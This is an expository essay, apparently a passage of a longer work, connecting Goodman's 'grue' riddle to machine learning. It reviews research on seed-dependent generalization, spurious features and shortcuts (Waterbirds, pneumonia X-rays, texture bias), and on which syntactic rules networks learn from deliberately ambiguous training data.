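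*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later evidence that the spread on swapped sentences reflects two groups of models rather than random variation around a single solution. Sorting the hundred models by their accuracy on the overlap sentences gives nearly the same two groups as sorting them by where their weights lie. The two groups occupy separate basins, regions of low training loss with higher loss in between. This fits an earlier suggestion by McCoy and colleagues that training can settle in any of many equally attractive places, with small accidents determining which one.

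### What the experiments add to Goodman

The rival regularities here came from ordinary training on ordinary data, whereas people often dismiss "grue" as a philosopher's invention that nobody would ever project. Some of the trained models were fairly sensitive to who did what to whom and others mostly matched words, and the developers could not tell from the MNLI scores which kind they had. The training procedure did not favour one regularity by default, so even when the data, the network and the training method are fixed, the regularity a model projects can still depend on the seed.

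Goodman never had to explain why learners generalize differently from the same evidence, since everyone projects "green". McCoy and colleagues point out that children learn similar grammars from different sentences, whereas the models they trained generalized differently after seeing the same sentences.

The comparison with Goodman is imperfect in two ways, though. First, word overlap is a simple rule rather than a gerrymandered one, and it is an open question whether spurious features of this kind are grue-like at all. Second, the experiments test what models project, not what is projectible. We can call the word-matching models wrong only because we already know what "entails" means.

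### Newer and larger models

The evidence is mixed on whether models larger than BERT, trained on more text, agree more with each other, and it comes from small models. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, pretrained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and compared ten seeds at each size. Accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests was much the same across seeds, apart from two runs of the largest model whose training had been unstable. The runs agreed less on individual answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of runs ended at about 0.5. Some of the disagreement surely comes from guessing, since small models haven't learned many of the answers, and two models that guess will disagree without having learned different rules.

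Van der Wal and colleagues also found large differences between seeds on tests of gender bias, but attributed them to unreliable tests, some of which were small or badly made. The same doubt applies to the occupation results of D'Amour and colleagues, but not to the results on swapped sentences, where the right answer isn't in dispute.

Making a model larger does not by itself make its training runs agree. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT a thousand times each on one task. After removing the variation due to the choice of test examples, it estimated a standard deviation between runs of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. These runs differed on the original distribution, so this is not underspecification in the strict sense.

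The most direct recent evidence comes from Yang and Park's (2026) *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained a small language model 278 times on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, so the model had to infer the map from these statements. They then fine-tuned every model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning question, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The questions in the shifted test mixed cities from both groups.

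Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, differed by no more than 5 per cent between runs. The median model answered 89 per cent of new same-group questions correctly. On mixed questions, each run's best score ranged from 7 to 50 per cent, and only 15 of the 278 runs reached 30 per cent. The tenth of runs with the lowest pretraining loss included two of those 15, about as many as a random tenth would.

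Yang and Park then investigated how the successful runs differed from the others. They trained two poor models to imitate a good model's outputs on the pretraining text. The outputs became more alike, but accuracy on mixed questions stayed at about 7 per cent. A model can therefore agree more closely with another on cases both have seen without extrapolating more like it. Training the poor models to copy the good model's internal representation of the cities raised their accuracy to 27 and 28 per cent.

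The cities are an artificial world, and the networks had only six layers. But Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment in Pythia models of 160 million and 410 million parameters that other researchers had pretrained with several seeds. At the smaller size, copying a strong run's representation raised accuracy on unfamiliar two-step questions from 26 to 40 per cent. Nobody has published anything comparable for the largest models in use. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across many seeds are rare even for fine-tuning because of the cost, and it uses only three seeds itself.

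### Accuracy on the line

The main objection is that these examples are unusual. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's held-out accuracy against its accuracy after a shift. They rescaled both axes to stretch out the values near 0 and 100 per cent, and on many shifts the points then fell almost exactly on a line. For 219 ImageNet classifiers tested on newly collected photos, held-out accuracy accounted for 99.6 per cent of the variation in accuracy after the shift, with both rescaled. For 162 satellite-image classifiers tested on later years, the figure was 98.4 per cent. Convolutional networks and older nearest-neighbour methods fell on the same lines, and changing the training set size or training time only moved models along them.

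Accuracy still dropped after the shift, but predictably, so models with equal held-out scores also had nearly equal scores on the shifted data. This is strong evidence that seeds often matter little to average accuracy, and the ObjectNet result of D'Amour and colleagues fits it well. It does not show that the models give the same answers, because two models can each be wrong about a tenth of the patients without being wrong about the same ones.

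Miller and colleagues themselves reported exceptions, including Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for training models to detect breast cancer. Its test images come from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95 per cent held-out accuracy scored between about 50 per cent (chance) and 95 per cent at the new hospital. Averaging each model's results over ten runs did not remove the spread.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) used the same images in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks, using ten seeds for each, and recorded the results after each of ten passes through the data. Within almost every network, the versions with higher held-out accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital. The pattern disappeared when they pooled the networks and kept only the tenth pass, as a typical study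 would. Those models had equal held-out accuracy, but their accuracy at the new hospital varied widely. The trend was much clearer among extra models trained with a penalty for being similar to one another, which ordinary training would not produce. But they also found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets without the penalty. When this happens, choosing the model with the highest held-out accuracy tends to mean choosing one that does worse after the shift.

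Later papers question the benchmarks. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift reveals whether a model relies on spurious features, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most leading benchmarks still show the line, so they conclude that these benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting such reliance. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) adds that the usual benchmarks may be too easy for large pretrained models, whose pretraining data may include similar images.

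That answers Miller if benchmarks are meant to expose a reliance on spurious features, since a benchmark with a clean line does this poorly. But if they are meant to sample the shifts that models ordinarily encounter, the clean lines are a finding, and dropping benchmarks because they show a line would discard that finding.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid this difficulty in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* by looking inside the existing benchmarks. They searched each shifted test set for a large group of examples on which models with better held-out accuracy do worse. In chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation across models was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000. Searching for negative correlations tends to turn them up, so the researchers chose the subset using some models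 and measured the correlation on others. The search also didn't always find a large subset. In PACS, a collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest was 6 per cent of the test images. These checks make a fluke unlikely, but nobody could have identified the X-ray subset without first seeing which models failed on which images. The researchers wrote in the preprint that the line is "often" an artifact of averaging, but in the published version they write that it "can be" one, which is as much as the evidence supports.

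### What a stress test can settle

After a mild shift, held-out accuracy may predict average accuracy on the new data very well, but developers can't tell from the held-out score alone when it won't, so they have to test for particular failures. D'Amour and colleagues describe several ways to do this: score subgroups separately, score data from a changed source such as the unseen camera, or alter one feature of an input and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

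A bad result on such a test identifies a regularity that the model should not have projected. A good result rules out only the rival regularities that somebody thought to test for. Suppose a developer trains fifty classifiers and keeps the one that does best on pixelated photos. The pixelated photos are now part of the data used to choose the model, and the developer still doesn't know what that model will do when the contrast changes.

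## Are spurious features grue predicates?

The wrong rules that stress tests uncover are usually easy to state without a word like "grue". One network classifies animals based on the ground they stand on, and another classifies X-rays based partly on which hospital took them. These rules are still a common example of Goodman's riddle in practice.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls such a rule a **shortcut**. A shortcut fits the training examples and passes the held-out test but fails on data from another source, where the intended rule would still work. It relies on a **spurious feature**, which predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model.

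Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example in which a network has to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always in the other two corners. The moons are also smaller. A network could therefore classify these images in at least three ways, by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by location. A simple network learned to use location, and it did no better than guessing when location no longer predicted category. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the network could not have inferred from these images that people meant it to use shape. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, would have avoided this particular shortcut by design.

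Location matches the category perfectly here, but most real correlations have exceptions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) argues that a correlation's strength should not determine whether it counts as spurious. But strength does affect the comparison with Goodman, because "green" and "grue" fit the evidence equally well.

### The argument for the identification

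Someone who thinks that spurious features are grue predicates could argue as follows:

1. The shortcut and the intended rule agree on every training example.
2. They disagree on some inputs that the model will meet later.
3. So the training examples cannot show which of the two to extend.
4. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are related in the same way.
5. So the feature behind the shortcut is a grue predicate.

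The first premise is true of the stars and moons but false of many real datasets. Even where it is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because evidence can fail to decide between two hypotheses even when neither contains an odd predicate. Goodman's third-son example uses only ordinary words.

Deng and Varzi (2019), in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, connect the riddle to a classifier that supposedly recognized criminals from portraits. Critics found that it relied on whether the person was frowning. According to Deng and Varzi, the answer to Goodman in learning theory is to prefer the simplest hypothesis, which selects "green", but a rule based on frowning is also simple, so the same preference allows it. If they are right, simplicity rules out "grue" but not frowning, which is a good reason to think the two have different faults.

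### A label that flips

Some spurious features are grue predicates. In the cat and dog example, the unwanted function reverses its answers when the pixel turns yellow. Aaronson and colleagues also give a version that depends on time. The intended function labels emeralds green and sapphires blue, while the unwanted function does the same before a time *T* and the opposite afterwards. If all the training examples come from before *T*, every premise of the argument is true.

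Time doesn't predict the label in this example, since emeralds and sapphires both appear before *T*. The pixel in the cat and dog photos doesn't predict the label either, because it is red for both animals. So only the compound, such as "a dog with a red pixel or a cat with a yellow one", is a spurious feature, not the time or the pixel by itself.

We can call a predicate **bent** if it picks out one property among the cases already examined and a different property beyond them. "Grue" is bent, and so is the compound of animal and pixel. In both, an irrelevant feature switches which value of the relevant feature satisfies the predicate. An ordinary shortcut instead replaces the relevant feature with an irrelevant one.

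### Cows and grass

The standard example of a shortcut is a network that recognizes cows on grass but not on a beach. In an idealized version, every cow in the training photos stands on grass and every camel on sand. The rules "label it by the animal" and "label it by the ground" then fit those photos equally well, which is the same underdetermination as in Goodman's riddle.

But "grass" is not bent. Suppose the next photos show cows on beaches and camels in meadows. The generalization that animals on grass are cows fails, but our other generalizations about grass still hold. Grass is still green, it grows in soil and sheep eat it. The compound of animal and pixel applied only to dogs in the training photos, so the animals it applied to barked, fetched sticks and chased cats. Once the pixel turns yellow, the compound applies to cats, and all of these generalizations fail at once.

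The rule about grass is therefore closer to Goodman's accidental generalizations. "Every animal photographed on grass is a cow" is true of the training photos, just as "every man in this room is a third son" may be true of a particular room. Like the claim about the room, it does not support counterfactuals, since photographing a camel on grass would not have made it a cow.

Even this comparison slightly understates how reasonable it is to use grass as a cue for cows. Cows are on grass because they eat it, and Geirhos and colleagues note that many shortcuts come from natural relationships of this kind. An animal in a British field is probably a cow or a sheep, so someone who could see only the field would be right to guess one of the two. The mistake is to extend a regularity that holds locally to places where it doesn't.

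### When the data favour the shortcut

A chest X-ray study by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, shows how well such a local regularity can work. They trained networks on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and used images from Indiana as an outside test. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with roughly 1 per cent of those from each of the other two sources.

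They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on those from Indiana. Ranking patients only by their hospital would have scored 0.861 on the first test.

To test whether the difference between hospitals was responsible, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied the share of pneumonia cases from each. When 5 per cent of the patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, the held-out score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its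 scores are imprecise, but the gap in the second experiment is too large to be due to chance.

Only indirect evidence supports the common retelling of this study, in which the pneumonia network used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The token showed up on heat maps from a separate network that Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital. Even that network could work without the token, because most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify where it came from. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, later found the same pattern with COVID-19, with high accuracy on X-rays from familiar sources and poor accuracy on others.

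This is unlike the evidence about emeralds, because each new batch of X-rays from the two hospitals would favour a network that takes the hospital into account. Doing so is reasonable there, since a new patient at Mount Sinai really was much more likely to get a pneumonia label, and a doctor would want to know that. The regularity is projectible to further patients at the same hospitals, but it gives no information about patients in Indiana.

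### Texture or shape?

Even establishing which regularity a network projects can be hard. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks sorted them into sixteen categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time and ResNet-50 22.1 per cent.

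The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The same kind of network, trained on these pictures, chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. This kind of network can therefore use shape, and its preference for texture came at least partly from the data.

Texture is an odd example of a spurious feature, however, because elephant skin is excellent evidence of an elephant almost everywhere that people would use an image classifier. The ImageNet labels don't determine what to call a cat with elephant skin, so "cat" counts as the right answer only because that is what people call it.

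The finding itself is now in doubt. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the hybrid images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and that the textures still contained bits of outline. The human participants also answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary photos and measured how much accuracy survived:

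| What they removed | How | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | Smoothing that keeps edges | 98% | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| Overall shape | Shuffling a 3 × 3 grid | 97% | 83% | 94% | 96% |
| Local shape | Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid | 76% | 28% | 62% | 76% |

CLIP, a vision-language model trained to match images with captions, came closest to people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older network depended mainly on local shapes, not on texture. They acknowledge that no filter removes one cue completely and that shuffling adds edges. But *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence using a different method, a new set of images in which shape and texture are both easy to recognize. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was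 0.77 on the hybrid images and 0.49 on the new ones. Newer CLIP-type vision-language models preferred shape on the new images.

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. *The Shape of Events* (2026) treats the two kinds of test as complementary, because a network that prefers texture when the cues conflict may not depend on it when they agree. The researchers also faced a version of Goodman's problem. The hypotheses that a network uses texture and that it uses local shape fit its answers on ordinary photos about equally well, and the texture hypothesis looked right until someone made images for which the two predicted different answers.

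### When the data favour the intended rule

The first premise of the argument fails in another way in Waterbirds, a widely used test for spurious features. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The background matches the type of bird in about 95 per cent of the 4,795 training images. Of the 240 exceptions, only 56 are waterbirds on land.

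A rule that used only the background would label 95 per cent of these images correctly, while one that used the bird could label them all correctly. The intended rule therefore fits the data better, and it would also score higher on an ordinary held-out test. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 until it labelled every training image correctly, exceptions included. Its accuracy on new images averaged 97.3 per cent, but was only 60.0 per cent on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. They also fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, where words like "never" tend to occur in examples labelled as contradictions. Its accuracy averaged 82.5 per cent, but was 65.7 per cent on its worst group.

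A network can label all the exceptions correctly in training and still do badly on new ones. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) compared models of different sizes on Waterbirds, giving extra weight to the rare groups. A small model misclassified 17.7 per cent of the worst group in training and 26.6 per cent on new images. Models large enough to make no training errors misclassified at least 42.4 per cent of the worst group on new images.

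Their explanation is that a large model can use the background for most images and memorize the exceptions. Using the birds would also require some memorizing, since some birds are hard to recognize, and training tends to find the solution that requires less. Simulations supported this, since larger models no longer did worse on the rare groups when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) adds that once a model has memorized the exceptions, learning the intended feature would not reduce its training error any further.

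A large model trained on Waterbirds ends up with a rule close to Goodman's definition of grue, even though Waterbirds might seem the least grue-like case so far because its data do not leave the rule open. Roughly, the model answers "waterbird" if an image was in the training set and shows a waterbird, or was not in the training set and shows water. Replacing "in the training set" with "examined before *t*" gives a bent predicate of the kind Goodman described.

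The description is only rough. A model that classified new images purely by background would get every waterbird on land wrong, but the ResNet-50 got most of its worst group right. The model also recognizes the exceptions by their individual details, not from a stored list of images it has seen. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) finds that a small set of neurons is largely responsible for this and hardly affects the other images. Some of the apparent mistakes may be correct, since *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that three landbird species are labeled "waterbird".

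Any overfitted model has something of this form, but a held-out test normally reveals it. In Waterbirds, average accuracy does not reveal it, because waterbirds on land make up only about 1 per cent of the images.

### Retraining the last layer

An image classifier that relies on the background may still be able to recognize the bird. Its last layer produces an answer by taking a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers compute. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) retrained only the last layer, using a small set of images in which all four combinations of bird and background were equally common. Accuracy on the worst-performing group in the Waterbirds dataset rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2.

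They also trained networks on versions of the data with different numbers of exceptions and tested them, without any retraining, on birds against plain grey:

| Training images in which the background matches the bird | Worst-group accuracy, land and water backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, plain grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

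The last row is the closest to Goodman's situation, since those training images contain no exceptions. The network trained on them largely projected the background, yet it could distinguish the birds almost as well as the other networks could. So a network can represent the intended feature without relying on it. We can't predict which regularity a network will project from knowing only which features it has computed, just as we can't predict whether someone will use "green" or "grue" from knowing only that they understand both.

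Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for an image is roughly its score for the bird plus its score for the background. This is evidence that the network doesn't apply a bent rule to new images. When the scores are added, a watery background makes the answer "waterbird" more likely whatever the bird is. No such sum can reproduce the rule that flips with the pixel, because under that rule the same animal counts towards opposite answers depending on the pixel.

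Networks do not always learn the intended feature so well. The Waterbirds networks had already trained on ImageNet, which may have taught them about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained others from scratch on images with a simple digit in the top half and something harder to recognize in the bottom half. The two halves always agreed in training, and the networks scored zero on the worst group when tested on images whose halves disagreed. Retraining on the existing features still let the networks recognize the bottom half when it showed a digit or a piece of clothing, but this worked much less well when it showed a car or a truck.

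Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, nearly half of the benign cases had a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64 to 86 per cent, but lowered it on benign lesions without one from 94 to 78 per cent. Heat maps suggested that some neurons responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Such a neuron comes close to a bent feature, because what it detects depends on an irrelevant condition, and changing its weight does not remove that dependence.

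Retraining does not solve the riddle even where it works, because it needs images in which bird and background disagree, and someone has to label those images by the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues also ran the task in reverse, with the background as the label and the bird as the spurious feature, and got similar results. Whether a feature is spurious depends on what people want the network to do.

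### How much of the riddle is in a shortcut

The best argument for treating shortcuts as grue predicates considers the problem from the learner's point of view. An image classifier starts from pixels, and both "cow" and "grass" are complicated functions of pixels. Calling "grass" an ordinary predicate and the compound of animal and pixel a bent one relies on human vocabulary. But Goodman's symmetry argument shows that the form of a definition can't justify preferring one vocabulary to another. If two functions fit the training photos equally well, the learner has the same problem whether or not people have a short word for the wrong one.

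This is right about underdetermination, and it makes shortcuts a good example of the difference between projected and projectible regularities. The star-and-moon network projected a regularity that fitted all its evidence and passed the held-out test, but still failed.

But whatever form the definitions take, we can distinguish a bent predicate from an accidental correlation by checking whether the predicate's other generalizations still hold when one fails. After the link between grass and cows breaks, "grass" remains useful for many other predictions, and the background is still good evidence of where the photographer was standing. The predicate that combines animal and pixel is not useful in this way, because its other generalizations break at the same point. This leaves open why we should trust "grass" for those other predictions, which is the question Goodman asked.

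Spurious features and grue predicates also call for different remedies. A developer can refute the rule about grass by taking photographs of cows on beaches. Photographs with yellow pixels would also refute the compound in the cat and dog example, but another compound that bends at a condition the photographs still don't cover would fit the enlarged collection just as well. Conversely, a theory that excluded every bent predicate would still allow a network to label cows by the grass.

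## Which rule a model learns from deliberately ambiguous data

Waterbirds is a messy test of inductive bias because its training images contain exceptions and the networks had already been trained on other photographs. Researchers can get a cleaner test by writing the training data themselves. They pick two rules, train a model only on examples where both rules give the same answer, then test it on examples where the answers differ. The training examples correspond to emeralds examined before *t*, and the test examples to emeralds first examined afterwards. The models usually start from random weights, since earlier training on a lot of ordinary text tends to bias a model toward one of the rules.

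### Two rules for asking a question

The most common task is to turn an English statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does" or "don't") to the front. One possible rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. Another moves the main auxiliary, which is the one that belongs to the sentence's main verb. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, give these examples:

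| Statement | Question in the training data? | Move the first auxiliary | Move the main auxiliary |
|---|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Yes | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | The same question |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | No | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

The first rule is linear because it depends only on word order. The second, which English speakers use, is hierarchical because it depends on how the words group into phrases.

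The linguist Noam Chomsky based his argument from the poverty of the stimulus on such questions. He argued that children rarely hear a question like the one about the unicorn who doesn't sing, yet they all learn to move the main auxiliary, and he concluded that they have an innate bias towards hierarchical rules. Some linguists think that children hear more of these questions than Chomsky supposed. If he was right about how rare they are, children are in the gemmologist's position, with evidence that fits two rules and a strong tendency to project one of them.

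In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) gave neural networks the same problem. They generated sentences from a small fragment of English and ended each with a marker indicating whether to form the question or copy the statement unchanged. Training included statements like the second one in the table, but only for copying. Without them, a network might reasonably have treated such sentences as impossible. The researchers scored only the first word of each question because the networks often garbled the rest.

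Researchers trained 1,200 recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit two rules, moving the main auxiliary or moving the first one. Only one of the six network designs produced a strong tendency to move the main auxiliary, and networks of the same design often generalized differently. In one design, most networks moved the first auxiliary, but one moved the main auxiliary almost every time.

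McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained over 3,500 networks and found that technical details with no obvious connection to grammar could change which rule a network learned. Two popular designs, the GRU and the LSTM, do about equally well in most applications, but with the same attention mechanism, the median GRU moved the main auxiliary 78 per cent of the time and the median LSTM 5 per cent. This may be partly because an LSTM's internal values can grow without limit, which makes it easier to count words and so track their positions. When the researchers bounded those values, the LSTM's figure rose to 43 per cent.

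The GRU had no general bias towards hierarchical rules, however. On a second task, changing past-tense verbs to the present, a network could make each verb agree with its subject or with the most recent noun. All the ordinary recurrent designs that learned the task made verbs agree with the most recent noun. The only design that learned the hierarchical rule on both tasks was given the correct parse tree of every sentence and computed its output by following that tree. When given incorrect trees, it learned the linear rule. Yet both the ordinary and the tree-based networks could learn either kind of rule when the training data required it.

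A network can learn the hierarchical rule for questions without correct parse trees. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) gave neural networks a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. After training on plain sentences, some of these networks clearly tended to follow the hierarchical rule.

### A single training example

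Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, took ambiguity much further. If *f*(3) = 6, then *f*(4) could be 6 (a constant), 7 (adding 3), 8 (doubling) or any other number. They wrote numbers as strings of repeated symbols and trained each network on one example, such as five *a*s paired with ten *b*s. After training a hundred networks of each design, they tested them on slightly shorter and longer strings. Transformers and convolutional networks always gave the constant answer. LSTMs with attention changed their rule with the size of the example:

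| Training example | Runs that gave a constant | Runs that added | Runs that doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 → 10 | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 → 20 | 18% | 40% | 28% |
| 15 → 30 | 0% | 15% | 83% |
| 20 → 40 | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The remaining runs followed none of the three rules exactly. Each of the four examples fits all three rules, so the change must come from the network. Kharitonov and Chaabouni suggest that these LSTMs avoid adding very large numbers.

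Counting the runs that follow a rule exactly misses weaker preferences, so they also measured each rule's **description length**. They trained a network on the original examples, then revealed the rule's answers to the test inputs a few at a time, retraining after each step. Before revealing an answer, they recorded −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to that answer. The description length is the sum of these values, so it is lower when the network gives the rule's answers higher probabilities. In a task with nested strings, only 5 per cent of LSTMs without attention followed the hierarchical rule exactly, and none followed the linear one. However, the description length was 31 for the hierarchical rule and 62 for the linear one, a clear preference for the hierarchical rule. Convolutional networks had the opposite preference on the same strings, with 203 for the hierarchical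 rule and 0 for the linear one.

The LSTMs' preference seems to conflict with the results of McCoy and colleagues. Kharitonov and Chaabouni attribute the difference to dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. They used a rate of 0.5, while the earlier study used 0.1. When they lowered the rate, their networks shifted towards the linear rule.

### What the network has to predict

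Early studies found that transformers, the design behind today's language models, preferred linear rules. In 2023, Murty and colleagues found that transformers could switch to the hierarchical rule if training continued long after they had fitted the training data. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) traced much of this disagreement to the training objective. The early studies corrected the network only on the question it produced, while Murty and colleagues used language modelling, in which the network predicts every next word, including those in the original statement.

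Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives on five tasks. Nearly all the networks scored close to 100 per cent on new ambiguous examples, but only language modelling consistently led to high accuracy on examples that distinguish the rules. It averaged about 76 per cent on English questions, and some seeds reached 100. Language modelling also trains the network to predict the statement, which may help because the network must choose the right verb after "My unicorn who doesn't sing", and this is easier if it tracks the main subject. This can't be the full explanation, because one objective that trained the network to predict only the output matched language modelling on two other tasks at some settings, and with a deeper network it got three of five seeds to 100 per cent on English questions.

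The researchers also looked for the two rules inside a single network. A transformer combines information from different words through components called attention heads, and they removed selected heads without changing any other weights. Early in training, one network answered about 30 per cent of the deciding questions correctly, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Removing one set of heads raised this to 100 per cent, and removing another lowered it to 0 while accuracy on ambiguous questions stayed at 100. They used a few deciding sentences to select the heads, but the same procedure failed on untrained networks, so the selection alone could not have produced the rules.

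Both subnetworks were still present at the end of training, even when the whole network had moved towards the hierarchical rule. The linear subnetwork disappeared only when the training data included questions it got wrong. This fits the idea that ambiguous data leave two rules in competition. However, networks with one head per layer generalized about as well on average without containing either subnetwork, so a network can generalize hierarchically without such competition.

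### Statements that sway the questions

Qin and colleagues kept the network and the 50,000 ambiguous questions fixed and varied the statements that the network only had to copy. In a right-branching statement, such as the one about the dogs that do wait, the relative clause comes at the end. In a **centre-embedded** statement, such as the one about the unicorn who doesn't sing, the clause separates the subject from its verb. Neither rule for questions applies to copying, so these statements provide no direct evidence for either.

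The researchers trained 50 networks on each version of the data, using the same 50 random seeds each time. Every network scored 100 per cent on new ambiguous questions. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured moving the main auxiliary. When 99 per cent were right-branching and 1 per cent centre-embedded, they consistently moved the first auxiliary. Without any centre-embedded statements, accuracy on the deciding questions was about 25 per cent. Guessing among the four auxiliaries would give 25 per cent and the linear rule would give 0, so these networks seem to have had no rule for a kind of sentence they had never seen. Qin and colleagues instead write that networks trained without centre-embedded statements fall back on shortcuts.

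Centre-embedded statements probably make a model more likely to learn the hierarchical rule, because word order in them is a poor guide to which words belong together. In "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table", the verb "are" agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. A network that learns to connect a subject to its verb across an intervening clause has learned most of what it needs to find the main auxiliary.

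With mixed statements, the results depended on the seed and on when training stopped. Qin and colleagues tested each network every 2,000 steps. In some networks, accuracy on the deciding questions settled at either 100 or 0 per cent. Others kept swinging between the rules, sometimes until the end of training, while their accuracy on ambiguous questions remained perfect. On the original dataset, every network went through a stage of moving the first auxiliary, and some later switched rules. The same network can therefore project different rules at different points in training.

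The variety of the copied statements also mattered. Qin and colleagues measured it by counting distinct syntax trees, ignoring differences in vocabulary. With fewer than five centre-embedded trees, training was stable but did not produce a general rule. The networks moved the main auxiliary in sentences built like the ones they had copied, and guessed when the structure was very different. With 5 to 20 trees, training was unstable, and with at least 50 it reliably produced the hierarchical rule. But when 99 per cent of the statements were right-branching, more variety among the remaining 1 per cent made the networks commit to the linear rule. Diverse data therefore encouraged the networks to adopt a general rule, but not necessarily the hierarchical one that English follows. Qin and colleagues warn that these findings, from small networks with a vocabulary of 72 words, may not carry over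 to larger models.

### A third rule

Networks can also follow a rule that the researchers did not have in mind. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every valid training string had properly nested brackets, and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could either check the nesting or count. The test strings, like "())(", had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were not properly nested.

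Most networks followed one of these two rules to some degree, but a small group classified strings by whether they began with an opening bracket. That rule alone would have mislabelled half of the invalid training strings, yet these networks labelled them correctly. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks used the rule only on unfamiliar strings, perhaps through a mechanism left over from early in training.

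On that description, the networks' overall rule resembles "grue", since it uses one property for strings in the training data and another for strings outside it. But the same rule can be described more simply, without mentioning the training data. A string is valid if it has equal numbers of both brackets and starts with an opening one. The two descriptions give the same answer for every possible string. As with "green" and "grue", whether the rule appears to change outside the observed cases depends on the words used to state it. Evidence about the networks' internal mechanism could still favour one description as an account of how they work.

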